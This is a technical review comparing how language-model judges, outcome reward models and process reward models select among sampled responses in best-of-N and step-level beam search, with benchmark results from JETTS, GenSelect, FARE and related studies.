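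Suppose the judge compares the three solutions to the jacket problem. It prefers solution A to solution B in both orders, but picks whichever comes first when it compares A with C or B with C. Solution A then has 1.5 points, C has 1 and B has 0.5. A ranks first because it beat B, even though its comparison with C was a tie.

Position bias can be severe. When the judges tested by Villuri and colleagues didn't start with a verdict, swapping the order of the responses changed their choice almost as often as if they had chosen at random, even though they had written an evaluation first. The rate may be much lower on pairs where the judge gave its verdict immediately. The swap keeps position from deciding the result, but it doesn't make a biased judge any better at recognizing the stronger response.

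A round-robin can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, leaving each with one point. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses rankings as rewards for training a generator, resolves cycles by asking the judge about each pair several times and counting the votes. It then accepts the results with the largest vote margins first and rejects any later result that would contradict the order so far. *RRC* also proposes a design that needs fewer calls, in which the judge compares each response only with a few fixed reference responses. With three references, ten responses would take 30 calls.

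*Joint Consistency* (2026) describes two alternatives to counting points. Elo, the rating system used in chess, updates the responses' ratings after each comparison. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strengths that best fit all the results together. Both can rank responses even when some pairs haven't been compared.

#### Does comparing work better than rating?

Zhou and colleagues found that pairwise judging had a higher average normalized helpfulness than pointwise rating on seven of the eight JETTS datasets. The exception was MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, where every method selected responses that were worse than those from greedy decoding. Some judges could do only one kind of judging, but the pattern largely held among those that could do both.

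A judging method could score higher on helpfulness than another and still not improve on greedy decoding. Pairwise judging improved on greedy decoding on two maths sets, GSM8K and MATH, but not on a third, CHAMP. On instruction following, both pairwise and pointwise judging helped on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval. GPT-4 Turbo scores the responses in AlpacaEval, while a program checks whether IFEval responses follow their instructions. Some of the gain on AlpacaEval may therefore reflect preferences that language models share.

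Landesberg compared the two methods on the same 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge both times:

| | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had rated equal although the reference scores differed. When it saw both responses together, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of those choices were correct. So the judge could often tell the responses apart, even though its separate ratings didn't show a difference. The overall recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response.

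These are choices between two responses, and Landesberg's evidence on larger sets is mixed. An estimate for best-of-4 put recovery at 51.3% with comparisons and 20.7% with ratings, but almost none of the prompts had a complete set of comparisons. A stricter test compared every pair among four responses and counted the tokens used. Comparisons did worse than ratings in that test, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Pairwise judging is the better default on this evidence, but a developer should test it at the intended N before paying for 45 or 90 calls.

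### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament uses far fewer comparisons. The judge compares responses in pairs, the winners advance, and the last one left is selected. Each match eliminates one response, so ten responses take nine matches. When a round has an odd number of responses, the version in *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) lets the unpaired one advance without a match. Ten responses then become five, three, two and one over four rounds. Matches within a round can run in parallel, but each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

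In a knockout, one bad verdict can eliminate the best response. Suppose only one of eight responses is correct, and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 80% of the time. It has to win three matches in a row, and its chance of doing so is 0.8³, or about 51%. In a round-robin, it could lose a match and still finish first. The risk is smaller when several responses are correct, because if one loses, another can still win. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which decides each match by a majority of verifiers that look at different aspects of the solutions, reports that early elimination of strong candidates was rarely a problem. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), accuracy on MATH rose with each round of a knockout among eight solutions.

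Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a judge specifically for knockouts. It reads two solutions to a maths problem, writes a check of both, and labels each one correct or incorrect. The tournament works as follows:

1. A program groups the solutions by final answer.
2. It pairs each solution with one from a different group.
3. If the judge accepts only one of the two, that one advances. If it accepts both, the program picks one at random, and if it rejects both, both are out.
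4. The rounds continue until one solution is left or all the remaining ones have the same answer.

On the jacket problem, solutions B and C would never be compared, because both give €80. Solution A would have to beat each of them to win. Grouping solutions by answer avoids matches that can't change the final answer, so a tournament among ten solutions often takes fewer than nine calls. Because the judge can reject both solutions in a match, the tournament can end with none left, so an implementation needs a fallback, such as the majority vote.

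The training data came from tournaments too. Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write 24 solutions to each problem, and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 343,000 tournaments among them. Of Gemini's 2.2 million comparisons, 1.3 million labelled both solutions correctly. After removing those in the wrong format, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the remaining 432,000.

They tested it with three generators and 16, 32 or 64 solutions per problem. On MATH-500, its average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 69.4% for the majority vote and 66.3% for the best of eight reward models. On the harder Olympiad Bench, it led the vote by only about one point, 33.9% to 32.8%, and the vote was more accurate in two of the nine combinations of generator and sample size. The judge was most useful on difficult problems. When choosing among Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, it selected a correct one for 62%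 of problems in the second-hardest quarter of MATH-500 and 10% in the hardest. An outcome reward model and a process reward model reached at most 43% and 6%.

Part of this advantage could come from better training data rather than pairwise judging. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on the same problems and solutions. It classified 62.3% of solutions correctly, compared with 67.3% for the pairwise judge. Every pair in this test contained two different answers, so the pairwise judge's input showed that at least one was wrong. The pointwise judge didn't have this information.

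The difference was smaller when selecting solutions. With 64 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, the knockout reached 79.2% on MATH-500. A majority vote after discarding the solutions the pointwise judge marked wrong reached 78.6%, which is three fewer problems out of 500.

### Listwise selection

A judge can also read all the responses at once and name the best. None of the judges in JETTS could do this, so Zhou and colleagues had to use ratings and pairs. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) found with QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 that reasoning models can do it without special training. They give the model the problem and a numbered list of solutions, and ask it to group the solutions by answer, examine where they contradict each other, eliminate those with clear errors and end with the number of the best one. Judging ten solutions this way takes one long call.

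The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits how many solutions a judge can compare in one call. QwQ-32B's window holds 40,960 tokens, including its own reasoning, so it is hard to fit more than 16 solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues shortened the solutions by having another model summarize them, and found no significant benefit from showing the judge the full reasoning instead. For larger sets, they ran a knockout between groups. With 64 solutions, four calls each pick the best of 16, and a fifth picks the best of the four winners. A pairwise knockout would need 63 calls in six rounds.

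Their test set had 256 problems from the AIME and HMMT maths competitions of 2024 and 2025, with 64 solutions to each by QwQ-32B:

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| 72-billion-parameter ORM | 66.8% |
| QwQ-32B judging each solution separately | 69.1% |
| QwQ-32B selecting from lists | 72.1% |
| The same, repeated eight times with a vote on the results | 73.4% |
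| Oracle | 85.2% |

The same model scored 3.0 points higher, a gain of about eight problems, when it compared solutions than when it judged them one at a time. But comparing 16 solutions at once was no more accurate than comparing two. Toshniwal and colleagues also ran the knockout with groups of 2, 4 and 8, and accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6%. The benefit of long lists is therefore fewer calls and fewer rounds.

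Repeating the selection raised the score by a little over a point. In their final experiments, Toshniwal and colleagues repeated it 32 times with the solutions in random order and took a vote. This also keeps a preference for certain positions in the list from deciding the result. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 87.1% with this method, compared with 84.0% with a plain majority vote.

They also tested whether the judge's calls would be better used to sample more solutions. With QwQ-32B, 16 solutions and 16 rounds of selection reached 71.9%, while a majority vote among 32 solutions reached 68.0%. With DeepSeek-R1-0528 and only four solutions, extra sampling did slightly better, reaching 82.8% compared with 82.4% for selection.

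### Training a small model to select

Small models are much worse at listwise selection when they are only prompted. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model repeatedly chose from lists of 2 to 16 solutions, and a program that had checked all the solutions beforehand rewarded it for choosing a correct one.

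They used only problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time. Every list had at least one correct solution, and at most half were correct, so the model couldn't get most of the rewards by picking at random. They trained one version on 37,000 maths problems and another on programming tasks. The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, when choosing among eight responses from the untrained Qwen3-1.7B. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, whose solutions have no short final answer to vote on.

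| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single response) | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on maths | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on code | 57.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
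| Oracle | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

Before training, the small model was barely better than no selector and far worse than the vote on AIME. Training on maths brought it close to a prompted model almost five times its size. The trained model's lead over the vote on each of the two 30-problem AIME sets means little, because it is only about half a problem and smaller than the variation between runs. Its 11-point lead on HMMT 2025 is better evidence that it beats the vote.

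The maths-trained model also selected well among responses from stronger generators. When it chose among responses by Qwen3-8B on HMMT 2025, it scored 56.3%, compared with 50.0% for the vote and 56.7% for the oracle. It gained much less on code. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that unit tests give a noisier reward, because a faulty program can pass them, and that comparing programs involves more considerations than comparing maths solutions. Training on maths improved selection on code about as much as training on code did.

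### Do verdict probabilities cure ties?

In pointwise judging, the probability of the verdict token can be used to rank responses that get the same verdict. This removes nearly all exact ties, but many of the remaining differences are tiny, which makes pointwise judging less attractive. *Auditing the Judge* measured the probability of "Yes" for three judges on GSM8K and MATH and found that between 68% and 96% of the values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

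Rounding easily erases the differences between probabilities near 1. For example, "Yes" probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 both round to 1.000. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) recommends recording the log-odds, log p(Yes) − log p(No), which rank the responses in the same order but spread them out, giving 9.2 and 13.8 for these two.

Such a difference may not reflect quality if the judge writes an evaluation first, because the evaluation largely settles the verdict before the judge states it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concluded that verdict-token probabilities can't reveal whether a judge that reasons in writing first had considered another verdict. Wang and colleagues likewise report that the probabilities often collapse in such judges.

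Liu and colleagues' pointwise judge scored one correct solution to a geometry problem at 0.0006 and another at 0.9999, though both used the same method in almost the same words. When they used this judge to select the highest-scoring solution, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.6% with 16 solutions to 76.4% with 64. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same kind of decline with their verifier.

Averaging over several evaluations helps, but it multiplies the number of calls. Another option is to ask the judge to write out a probability. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 how likely one response was to be better than another, its stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for those computed from its tokens.

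### Rating scales and prompt detail

The remaining way to improve pointwise ratings is to change the instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested this with ten recent reasoning models. In one experiment, they had the models rate the sentiment or toxicity of sentences that people had also rated. They varied the scale (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 or 0 to 100) and the prompt (minimal, moderately detailed or long).

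Judges' ratings were slightly closer to human ratings on finer scales. After conversion to a 7-point scale, the average difference was 0.44 points for ratings from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and 0.55 points for ratings on the two coarser scales. Changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points, mostly because judges rated toxicity too high on the scale from −3 to 3. Longer prompts reduced that problem. No model was consistently the best, and the ranking of the models changed with the scale and the prompt.

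A uniform shift in a judge's ratings matters less in best-of-N than in research that reports average ratings. If a judge rates all ten responses one point too high, their order stays the same unless several reach the top of the scale and tie.

In a second experiment, the judges decided whether answers to 600 very difficult questions were correct. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they had the reference answers, which a best-of-N judge doesn't have. The length of the prompt hardly affected their accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistakes they made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the minimal prompt and 52.4% with the long one.

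How well a judge selects depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. Suppose three of ten responses are right, and two judges each make two errors. The first accepts all three right responses and two wrong ones, so a random pick among the accepted responses is right 60% of the time. The second rejects two of the right responses and accepts only the third, so its pick is right. However, if only two responses were right and a strict judge rejected both, it would have no accepted responses to select from.

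A stricter prompt might therefore reduce ties at the top, but there is little evidence so far that rewording is enough. Zhou and colleagues tried a plain request for a rating from 1 to 5 and a list of five criteria worth one point each. Pairwise judging beat both on every dataset except MBPP+. They also wrote separate criteria for maths and code that told the judge to put correctness first, but these didn't close the gap between its performance on those tasks and on instruction following.

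## Judges against outcome reward models in best-of-N

An outcome reward model (ORM) needs ten short passes to choose among ten responses, while a judge that compares them in pairs may need 90 calls. Zhou and colleagues built JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling) partly to test whether judges choose well enough to replace ORMs. In best-of-N, only two judges, both with 70 billion parameters, beat the best ORM, and small ORMs beat small judges trained on the same data, although the paper's abstract calls judges "competitive" with ORMs. Newer judges have done much better on the same maths and code responses.

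### How JETTS works

JETTS covers ten fine-tuned judges from six families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and three ORMs with 8 to 27 billion. The evaluators choose among responses to problems from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Problems | Task | How responses are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade school maths | A program checks the final answer |
| MATH, hardest level | 1,324 | Competition maths | A program checks the final answer |
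| CHAMP | 270 | Competition maths | GPT-4o compares the answer with the correct one |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | Short programs | Unit tests |
| MBPP+ | 378 | Short programs | Unit tests |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Programs that call many different functions | Unit tests |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Open-ended instructions | GPT-4 Turbo compares the response with one of its own |
| IFEval | 541 | Instructions with checkable requirements | A program checks the requirements |

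Eight models generated the responses, giving 44 combinations of generator and dataset. Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (32B and 72B) generated responses for every dataset. Two maths models and two coding models, each with about 7 billion parameters, did so only for datasets in their own subject.

For each problem, the generator wrote one greedy response and nine random samples. Zhou and colleagues stored and scored all ten, so every evaluator chose from the same set. For each combination, they calculated normalized helpfulness (h), which is 0 for the greedy response and 1 for the oracle. They then averaged the 44 values with equal weight.

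### Judges and ORMs of different sizes

| Evaluator | Type | Mean h |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Judge | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | Judge | 0.171 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | ORM | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | Judge | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | ORM | 0.094 |
| OffsetBias-RM 8B | ORM | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Judge | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | Judge | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | Judge | 0.013 |
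| OffsetBias 8B | Judge | −0.020 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | Judge | −0.079 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | Judge | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B | Judge | −0.149 |
| Random pick | – | −0.193 |

The paper's leaderboard lists only the best ORM. The values for the other two are averages of the scores that Zhou and colleagues published for each generator and dataset.

Every evaluator beat a random pick, but four of the ten judges did worse than the greedy response, and seven did worse than the weakest ORM. The third 70-billion-parameter judge, Self-Taught Evaluator, only matched an ORM with 8 billion parameters. "Competitive" is therefore a fair description of only the two best judges.

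The lead of those two judges could come from their size rather than from the way they judge, since they have more than twice as many parameters as the largest ORM in the test. JETTS doesn't include a 70-billion-parameter ORM, which would have helped to settle this.

Only two pairs of models in JETTS allow a fairer comparison, in which the judge and the ORM have the same size and training data. Skywork's judge and ORM are both fine-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the ORM has a mean h of 0.094, compared with 0.039 for the judge. OffsetBias's judge and ORM are both fine-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the ORM has a mean h of 0.055, compared with −0.020 for the judge. The ORM scored higher in both pairs, although the judges could compare the responses directly.

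These pairs can't show whether written reasoning helps, because both judges give their verdict without writing an evaluation. Skywork-Critic 70B, the best judge in the test, also gives its verdict without one. SFR-Judge 70B writes an evaluation and did about as well as Skywork-Critic. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reasoning these judges write is not yet good enough to improve their verdicts, especially in maths and code.

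### Instructions, maths and code

Nearly all the judges were most helpful on instruction following. On maths they were less helpful, though mostly still better than greedy decoding, and on code they were mostly worse than it. The ORMs followed the same pattern, so it isn't peculiar to judges. These are the averages for the best ORM and a random pick, calculated from the published scores:

| | Maths | Code | Instruction following |
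|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Random pick | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Difference | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The greedy baseline explains part of the pattern. Greedy responses are much better than random samples in maths and code, but only slightly better in instruction following. An evaluator has to make up for that difference before h rises above zero. The ORM's largest improvement over a random pick was in maths.

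Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is an extreme case. On HumanEval+, its greedy responses passed the tests for 86.6% of problems, and randomly chosen samples passed for 81.5%. SFR-Judge 70B did best among the judges and ORMs, choosing responses that passed for 84.1%. It could tell good programs from bad ones to some extent, but a user would have done better with the greedy response.

Training seems to matter too. When Zhou and colleagues prompted the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B to act as a judge, the responses it selected were about as good overall as greedy responses. Fine-tuned judges of similar size did much better than it on instruction following and moderately better on maths, but worse on code, sometimes by a wide margin. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to judge training, which they say concentrates on instruction following, sometimes at the expense of other skills.

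Length explains little of the AlpacaEval gain from selecting with Skywork-Critic 70B, although judges may share GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long responses. Selection raised Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary score from 27.3% to 37.9% and its length-corrected score from 25.3% to 37.1%.

### Strong generators and the majority vote

A small judge would be most useful if it could improve a large generator, but in JETTS this worked only for instruction following. Zhou and colleagues plotted h against the ratio of the judge's size to the generator's. In maths, h rose with the ratio and was negative on average when the judge was about a tenth of the generator's size, as with an 8-billion-parameter judge and a 70-billion-parameter generator. In instruction following, judges helped at every ratio, and the ratio mattered less. In code, h was negative at every ratio and did not rise with it.

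The ratio rises when the judge is larger or when the generator is smaller, so the plot doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's size. The SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic families show this effect more clearly because each includes an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter judge. In both families, the larger judge has more than four times the mean h of the smaller one.

No judge reliably beat majority voting on GSM8K and MATH, the two maths datasets where Zhou and colleagues could use it. On GSM8K, only SFR-Judge 70B and Skywork-Critic 70B clearly improved on the vote, and only for weak generators. On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B clearly improved on it, for small and medium-sized generators. With responses from Llama-3.1-8B, SFR-Judge 70B reached 36.7%, compared with 33.1% for the vote, but with responses from Llama-3.1-70B it reached 51.8%, slightly below the vote's 52.5%.

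The ORMs did no better. On MATH, all three were less accurate than the vote for all six generators. The vote had a mean h of 0.29 there, and Skywork-Reward 27B had 0.16. For maths problems with a short final answer, the vote, which needs no evaluator, was usually the best choice in this test. It can't be used for programs or open-ended instructions.

### Why small judges looked as good as large ones

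The two sizes of Skywork-Critic are only 4 points apart on RewardBench, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would probably have chosen the smaller one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that RewardBench's pairs are easy because the responses differ in style. Results on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair, fit that suspicion. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists JudgeBench scores of 42.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version of J1, a judge that learned through reinforcement learning to reason before its verdict, and 60.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The same sizes of EvalPlanner, another judge, score 30.2% and 56.6%. Guessing gives 25%, because the judge has to be right with the responses in both orders. However, JudgeBench is also harder than RewardBench, and that alone could separate large judges from small ones.

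Another part of the explanation is that small differences in pair accuracy can grow when a correct response has many wrong ones to beat. Suppose only one of ten responses is correct, and a judge prefers it to any given wrong response 95% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, the correct response wins all nine of its comparisons with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. For a judge that is right 91% of the time, the probability is 43%, so a 4-point difference on single pairs becomes a 20-point difference. A response can win a round-robin without winning every comparison, but the difference between judges can still grow.

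### Newer judges on the same responses

The judges in JETTS date from 2024. Xu and colleagues, who include several of the benchmark's creators, later trained two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, and tested them on the same stored responses. FARE-8B starts from Qwen3-8B-Base, and FARE-20B from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token.

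They used 2.5 million training examples, far more than most earlier work. The examples covered comparing pairs of responses, rating responses, checking whole solutions and finding wrong steps. Some came from existing datasets. For others, they had 12 models answer questions with known answers, up to 20 times per question, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones.

Xu and colleagues trained the judge in rounds. In each round, the judge evaluated each example in a new batch four times. A program kept one randomly chosen evaluation with the right verdict, or discarded the example if all four verdicts were wrong. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on the kept evaluations. They shortened some of these to just the verdict, so that the judge would also learn to answer without an explanation.

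In the JETTS test, FARE compared every pair and gave only its verdict. The test covered 24 combinations of the four general-purpose generators with the maths and code datasets. This table gives mean h on those combinations, calculated from the two papers' published scores. "Other maths" is GSM8K and CHAMP.

| Evaluator | MATH | Other maths | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-20B | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
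| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| FARE-8B | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (ORM) | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (ORM) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Majority vote | 0.31 | – | – | – |

FARE-20B beat greedy decoding in all 24 combinations, including the 12 in code, where earlier judges had mostly done worse than greedy decoding. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, it selected a correct solution for 50.8% of problems, compared with 36.7% for SFR-Judge 70B and 53.5% for the oracle.

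FARE-20B also beat the majority vote on MATH by 11 to 18 points, depending on the generator, and the smaller FARE-8B beat it with all four generators. On GSM8K, where there is little left to gain, FARE-20B beat the vote with two generators and lost to it with the other two.

The results on MATH probably overstate how well FARE performs, because its training data included problems from that dataset. Xu and colleagues searched their data for text that overlapped with the test sets, but training on similar problems would still help a judge. Excluding MATH, FARE-20B still has a mean h of 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the 27-billion-parameter ORM.

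A better base model accounts for some of the improvement. Without extra judge training, gpt-oss-20B already had more than twice the ORM's mean h, and Xu and colleagues' training doubled it again. This training also made the model's verdicts more consistent. Across five pair benchmarks, swapping the order of the responses left the verdict unchanged on 78% of pairs for gpt-oss-20B and 83% for FARE-20B.

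Written explanations again made little difference. When Xu and colleagues asked FARE-20B to explain its verdict, its mean h was 0.49 instead of 0.50.

FARE-20B has fewer parameters than Skywork-Reward 27B, so its results are clear evidence that size was not what limited judges. They are weaker evidence that judges are generally better than ORMs, because the ORMs in the table are from 2024 and none was trained on FARE's data or from its base model.

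Tests of other recent judges are less relevant. Xu and colleagues compare FARE with J1 and with RM-R1, another judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason, but only on fixed pairs of responses. On JudgeBench, FARE-20B scored 64.3%, the largest J1 60.0% and the largest RM-R1 54.3%. *J4R* (2025) also tests RM-R1 on pairs. One of its benchmarks is called "Best-of-K", but the judge sees only two responses at a time. These scores are a poor basis for predicting how well J1 or RM-R1 would choose among ten responses, for the same reasons that RewardBench scores were.

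*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TIR-Judge, a judge that can use tools, and tests it on choosing among JETTS responses to BigCodeBench and IFEval and among solutions to AIME problems. The paper compares TIR-Judge's selections with a single response, a majority vote and one other judge, but not with an ORM.

### A judge that runs code

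*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared a tool-using judge with more recent ORMs. The judge checks a maths solution twice. The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the ones before. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it satisfies the conditions of the problem. The backward check can reveal an omission that a step-by-step reading would miss, such as when a solution solves an equation correctly but ignores a restriction on x.

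In each check, the judge lists what it needs to verify, works through the list, and then gives a verdict of true or false. While working through the list, it can write up to three short Python programs and read their output. The score for a solution is the probability of the "True" token, averaged over the two checks.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues built the judge from Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned it on 15,000 examples of such checks with correct verdicts, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. For the best-of-N test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and every evaluator chose from the same set. These are the results in percent:

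| Evaluator | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL judge, 4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted as a judge | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (ORM) | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a 25.2% improvement over the best ORMs, is the judge's lead in percentage points over Skywork-Reward-V2 on MATH-500. The best ORM on that test was the 70-billion-parameter one, which the judge beat by 23.6 points. The judge's lead over the best ORM is much smaller on GSM8K, where a process reward model did best. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the judge's 13-point lead there is a difference of four problems.

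The judge has less than a tenth of the parameters of the ORM it beat, so these results can't be due to model size. A version with 0.6 billion parameters still reached 62.2% on MATH-500.

Most of the lead seems to come from using a model that can reason about a solution before it gives a verdict. Prompting Qwen3-4B to check solutions was enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter ORM by 17 points on MATH-500. The new method without Python raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.4%, and Python added only another 1.6 points.

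The judge also benefited more from additional samples. When the number of solutions per problem increased from 32 to 128, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.8% to 79.0%, while that of the largest ORM rose only from 54.6% to 55.4%. However, the judge's two checks take about 8,300 tokens per solution, so choosing among 128 solutions takes more than a million tokens per problem.

Two weaknesses in the comparison make the size of the judge's lead uncertain. The ORMs were trained on preferences between responses, while the judge was trained on maths solutions labelled right or wrong, so its training was more relevant. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also don't report results for majority voting, which beat every ORM on MATH in JETTS, so beating ORMs there doesn't establish that a judge is worth using. Their judge reached 79.0% on MATH-500 with 128 solutions, but Liu and colleagues' knockout judge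 had already reached 79.2% with 64 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B.

### Judges that know the grading criteria

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gains outside maths and code. It tests judges on 400 open-ended questions, half in medicine and half in science. Each question has its own rubric, a weighted list of things a response should or shouldn't do. A medical rubric might give points for mentioning a drug's side effects and deduct points for recommending a dangerous dose.

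Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 40 responses to each question. Two judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated every response from 0 to 100, and a program kept the highest-rated one. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then scored the selected response against each item in the rubric.

The selected responses beat a single response in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of samples. The average gain was 7.8 points with four responses and 17.2 points with 40. Single responses scored between 26 and 55 points, depending on the generator and subject, so these gains are large. The average quality of the responses hardly changed as their number grew, so the gain came from selection.

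However, the judges' prompts included the full rubric that the grader used, which contained facts the judges might otherwise have lacked. In ordinary best-of-N, a judge has to infer what a good response would contain. The experiment therefore measures how well a judge applies detailed criteria, and its gains are probably larger than a judge without the rubric would achieve. One of the judges also belongs to the same model family as the grader, so the two may interpret the criteria similarly.

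Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't test an ORM. An ordinary ORM would have been at a disadvantage because it can't follow a new rubric for each question unless it was trained to. Some users have written criteria before they ask a question, such as a hospital with a checklist for advice to patients. For them, a judge's ability to apply those criteria without retraining may matter more than its results on JETTS, where no evaluator had a rubric written for the individual question.

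## Judges against process reward models in step-level beam search

In best-of-N, the evaluator ranks only finished responses, but in step-level beam search it also has to rank unfinished ones, sometimes after a single line. Zhou and colleagues also tested their ten judges in such a search, and a process reward model (PRM) with 7 billion parameters beat all of them, including three judges ten times its size. But according to studies from 2026, the same PRM can do serious harm outside maths, and a score for whether the steps so far are correct can be the wrong score for guiding a search.

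### How the search works

A step in this part of JETTS is one line of the response. Maths solutions often put each step on its own line, and a line of code is a natural unit as well. Zhou and colleagues used only the maths and code datasets, because the search needs responses that divide into steps. It works as follows:

1. The generator writes ten candidate first lines, one by greedy decoding and nine by random sampling.
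2. The evaluator ranks the ten, and a program keeps the best five.
3. The generator extends each of the five with two different next lines, one greedy and one random, which makes ten candidates again.
4. Ranking and extending alternate for up to ten levels. A response that has already ended gets no further lines.
5. Once all the responses still in the search have ended, the evaluator ranks them a final time, and the top one is the result.

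A pairwise judge needs up to 90 calls to rank ten candidates, two for each of the 45 pairs. Best-of-N requires one such ranking, but step-level beam search may require one at each of ten levels, for up to 900 calls plus a few for the final ranking. A PRM scores each candidate once, so it needs at most ten passes per level and 100 in all. Themis 8B, which can't compare pairs, was the only judge that rated candidates one at a time.

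None of these judges was designed for unfinished text, so Zhou and colleagues added to the prompt that the response might be incomplete and that the judge should focus on its "correctness and promise of leading to a correct final solution".

### Results in JETTS

The table shows each evaluator's mean normalized helpfulness (h) over the 36 combinations of six generators and six datasets. As before, h is 0 for the greedy response and 1 for the oracle.

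| Evaluator | Mean h in beam search |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.195 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.132 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.072 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.047 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.046 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 0.015 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.001 |
| Themis 8B | −0.021 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.083 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.100 |
| Random choice | −0.139 |

The 8-billion-parameter judges all scored close to zero, so hundreds of calls per problem gave almost no improvement over the greedy response.

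The PRM's lead comes mostly from maths, where it was by far the best evaluator. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K it reached an h of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for SFR-Judge 70B. Several judges also had a positive h in maths, but they rarely did better in beam search than in best-of-10, which takes far fewer calls. On MATH with the same generator, SFR-Judge 70B had an h of 0.42 in best-of-10 and 0.15 in beam search. (The comparison is approximate, because the two procedures produce different candidates and so have different oracles.)

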